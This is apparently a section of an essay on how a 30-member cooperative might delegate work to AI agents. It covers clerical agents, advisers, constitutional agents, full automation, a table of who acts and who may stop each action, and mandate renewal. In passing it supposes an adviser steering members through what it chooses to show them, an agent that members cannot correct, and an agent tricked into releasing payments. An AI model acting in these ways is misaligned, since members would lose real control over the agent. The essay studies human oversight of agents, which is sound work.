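The most cautious view is that agents should do only clerical work: recording, reminding and scheduling. Their mistakes are then mostly small, and members don't have to supervise an agent's judgement. Much of this work doesn't even need an agent. Schneier on Security's *AI & Humans* (2026) warns that bots can waste time and resources on tasks that "older, simpler systems could have accomplished just as well". For example, a script can send a message on each check-in date without any risk of misreading a joke as a task.

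Clerical work still needs checking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that can update customer records and organise a calendar, and reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Clerical work also takes some judgement, because somebody has to decide whether a remark is a task. A cooperative that used agents only as clerks would go without the longer list of risks that helped the mixed planning team.

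Letting agents advise and draft would keep that benefit. In *HAIF*, a framework for teams that combine people and AI, Bara (2026) argues that reviewers needn't be better than the AI at producing the work, because checking it is usually easier. For example, a programmer who couldn't write the best sorting method can still confirm that it works. This argument is strong where a check exists, but weaker for a summary, where finding an omission means reading the whole discussion. An adviser that chooses what people see can also steer them even though they formally make the decision, and approval fatigue makes this easier.

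### Constitutional agents

In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Nathan Schneider would give an agent more power than an adviser has, because he worries about who holds that power now. Whoever controls an online community's server usually controls the community, which he calls "implicit feudalism". Even Social.coop, a social media server that its members govern democratically, depends on a technical team that sometimes carries out decisions slowly or not at all.

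Schneider used to favour fixed software for this, made of modules that a community could combine. A voting module, for example, could automatically remove an administrator once enough members voted to do so. The same votes would always produce the same result, so nobody could manipulate the outcome. But the modules proved hard to build, few platforms adopted them, and people found ways to exploit the rules.

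The alternative is a constitutional agent, a bot with administrator powers that follows a constitution the community has written in ordinary language. The constitution could set out the community's values and exact procedures, such as the vote needed to amend it. It could even give one person all the authority. The agent would work out how to apply the rules with the platform's existing features, and a supermajority of members could override it. If the cooperative's constitution let two-thirds of members remove a forum moderator, the agent would count the votes and withdraw the moderator's access, and nobody with the server password could delay the removal.

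Schneider came to the idea reluctantly. He had thought that biases from training and design would keep models from being neutral, and had not trusted them with governance. He changed his mind because of the long, readable essay that Anthropic uses to shape Claude's behaviour, and because he saw people letting agents run their computers through OpenClaw, sometimes with chaotic results. Neither the essay nor this use of agents shows that such an agent can govern a community fairly.

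He also cites research at Metagov, a group he works with that studies online governance. It argues that AI probably saves little effort in governance, because people have to manage the bots instead. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) explains part of the problem: an agent's success on routine cases doesn't reveal whether the remaining cases take more work than average. The hours an organisation gains are

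H(1 − x) − m

where H is the hours the work used to take, x is the share of those hours that went on cases the agent can't handle, and m is the hours people now spend supervising it. Checking the cooperative's 200 tasks by hand takes ten hours a week. Suppose the agent handles 160 of them, but the other 40 took six of the ten hours. It saves four hours, and if members spend three hours supervising, they gain only one. If supervising takes five hours, they lose one.

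A constitutional agent would also need this supervision to check how it uses its powers, and it would have to interpret the rules. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that content moderation has never been only applying written rules. Moderators also discuss borderline cases and hear appeals, and communities could now hand those discussions to AI. If they did, members would lose the arguments through which they work out what their written rules mean. Letting an agent test objections in a governance meeting carries the same risk.

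The choice between fixed software and a constitutional agent depends on how clear the rule is. Ordinary software can count votes more reliably than a model can. Where a rule is vague, the agent has to decide what the members meant, which is the power they were trying to keep. Schneider's best reply is that most communities will never build the software, and their real alternative to an agent is an administrator who answers to nobody.

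If overriding the agent requires votes from two-thirds of all 30 members, or 20 people, a meeting of 18 could not stop the agent even if everyone agreed. The cooperative could let any three members suspend an action until the next meeting, where a majority of those voting would decide.

### The case for full automation

Supporters of full automation can say that human control is already weak. Few people vote, reviewers approve requests they haven't read, and in some experiments people working with a more accurate AI did worse than the AI alone. Human decisions are also slow. ForkLog's *AI Agents and the Future of Web3 Power in 2026* predicts that the next big conflict in blockchain governance will be between human-paced and machine-paced decisions. A DAO that takes five weeks to pass a proposal can't vote in time to respond to a theft that takes five minutes. An automated system could respond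 at once, take part in every meeting and treat everyone alike. Capponi and colleagues found that their agent matched most past DAO outcomes, and newer models should do better.

Matching outcomes doesn't show that an agent represents the people who voted, as the lopsided votes in that test show. The argument from speed is better, but it supports automating emergency measures that members have agreed beforehand, not choosing the organisation's purpose. Better models would make fewer errors and might pick up more context, but they wouldn't deal with all five tests because they couldn't settle a conflict of values. Jansen and Verdot's final stage for QOC DAO, where agents' scores become decisions without review, has this problem however accurate the scores are.

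A very capable agent could also be harder to correct. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds. Rost judges authority by six standards, including accountability, resistance to domination and corrigibility (whether people can correct the authority). Members who can't follow an agent's reasoning may not know when to overrule it, even if they keep the right to.

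### Ten actions in the cooperative

The cooperative can take different positions for different actions. This table applies the five tests to individual actions, from the safest to the most serious.

| Action | Who acts | Who may stop it | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a private reminder | Agent | The recipient, or a colleague who pauses it | A mistake costs little |
| Mark a task done when its owner reports it finished | Agent | The owner | The owner sees the change and can reverse it |
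| Add a task in a member's name | Agent drafts, the member accepts | The member | Nobody should have to disprove a promise |
| Assign a paid weekend shift | Software, by a rotation members chose | Anyone on the rota, by arranging a swap | The pattern affects income |
| Freeze payments after a suspicious transfer | Agent | Two members of the finance circle | Waiting could do more harm than a false alarm |
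| Publish a summary before a vote | Agent drafts, a supporter and an opponent check | Any member, by adding a missing view | An omission could change the result |
| Put one role's work ahead of another's | Circle Lead | The circle, by adopting a policy | Values conflict |
| Promise a client a date | The member who fills the role | A colleague whose work the date depends on | The cooperative must answer for it |
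| Pay a supplier | The finance circle's signers | The finance circle, during the delay before payment | Members may not get the money back |
| Remove someone from a role | Circle Lead | The circle, if its policy allows an appeal | It can affect income, and the person deserves an explanation |

Freezing payments shows why there should be separate columns for who acts and who can stop the action. The agent may freeze payments alone because this gives it no power to spend and people can lift the freeze. It shouldn't release payments, even after a false alarm, because someone who had tricked it could use that power to finish a theft.

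In the last case, the agent should do very little. It can tell the Circle Lead which tasks would need a new owner, but it shouldn't suggest whom to remove or compile old reminders as evidence against anyone. A Circle Lead who knows the person can ask why the work stopped, and will have to face them afterwards.

The assignments depend on the cooperative's circumstances. A reminder sent to all 30 members instead of one could embarrass somebody, so it would need a person's consent. If the cooperative had no policy on appeals, nobody listed in the table could stop a removal, and members should adopt one before giving an agent any part in removals.

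### Setting, reviewing and ending the mandate

Bara recommends that teams keep a registry of everything they delegate to AI, recording how independently the AI works, why, and how well it has done. Every output also has a named person accountable for it. The cooperative's mandate could follow this pattern by listing each action on its own line with the name of the member accountable for it.

An agent would start each new kind of work by assisting and gain independence slowly. Bara suggests at least three work cycles, with few errors and no critical ones, before the AI produces work that a person fully reviews. After five more cycles, people can check only a sample, and after another eight the AI can act alone within set limits. With two-week cycles, this takes at least 32 weeks. The AI returns to closer supervision immediately after a critical error, and any team member can order this without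 approval. Bara deliberately makes independence slower to gain than to lose, because organisations under pressure tend to keep delegating more. Bara has not tested the framework in the field and describes the numbers as estimates.

The proposed starting sample is 20% of the agent's output. If the agent takes 200 actions in a cycle and 5% are wrong, a sample of 40 has about an 87% chance of including at least one error. If it takes a certain kind of action only ten times, a sample of two has about a 10% chance at the same error rate. The cooperative should therefore check every rare action, especially the serious ones.

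The mandate should end on a fixed date, perhaps after six months, unless members renew it by a recorded vote. Six months is shorter than Bara's 32 weeks, so members would vote at least once before the agent reached the most independent level. If members split 15 to 15 on keeping the agent, a mandate without an end date would continue, but with an end date, supporters would have to persuade at least one more member to renew it.

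Some changes, such as a different purpose or access to more data, should require a new decision before the end date. Shreves concludes from Event Horizon's switch to AI voters that "unauthorized mandate drift destroys legitimacy, even when outcomes are positive". A change of model should require one too, although a vendor may make it without asking. Under Bara's rules, a system that has never done a type of task starts as unproven, however capable it is in general. The cooperative could run the new model on a few old transcripts and return it to drafting until members have seen the results.

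Before each renewal, a member who doesn't manage the agent could report how many entries people corrected, how often they paused reminders and how many hours they spent supervising. The agent shouldn't write this report, since it would be judging its own work. If supervising the agent took longer than the upkeep it replaced, members would have a good reason to let the mandate lapse.

Members can only refuse to renew the agent if they can still do its work. Bara wants teams to do some delegated tasks without AI occasionally, so that people keep the skill to check them. The cooperative could turn the agent off for a week before every renewal vote and keep the record by hand, using its own copy of the data. If tasks went missing that week, members would know they needed to practise or simplify the record before they could freely refuse to renew.
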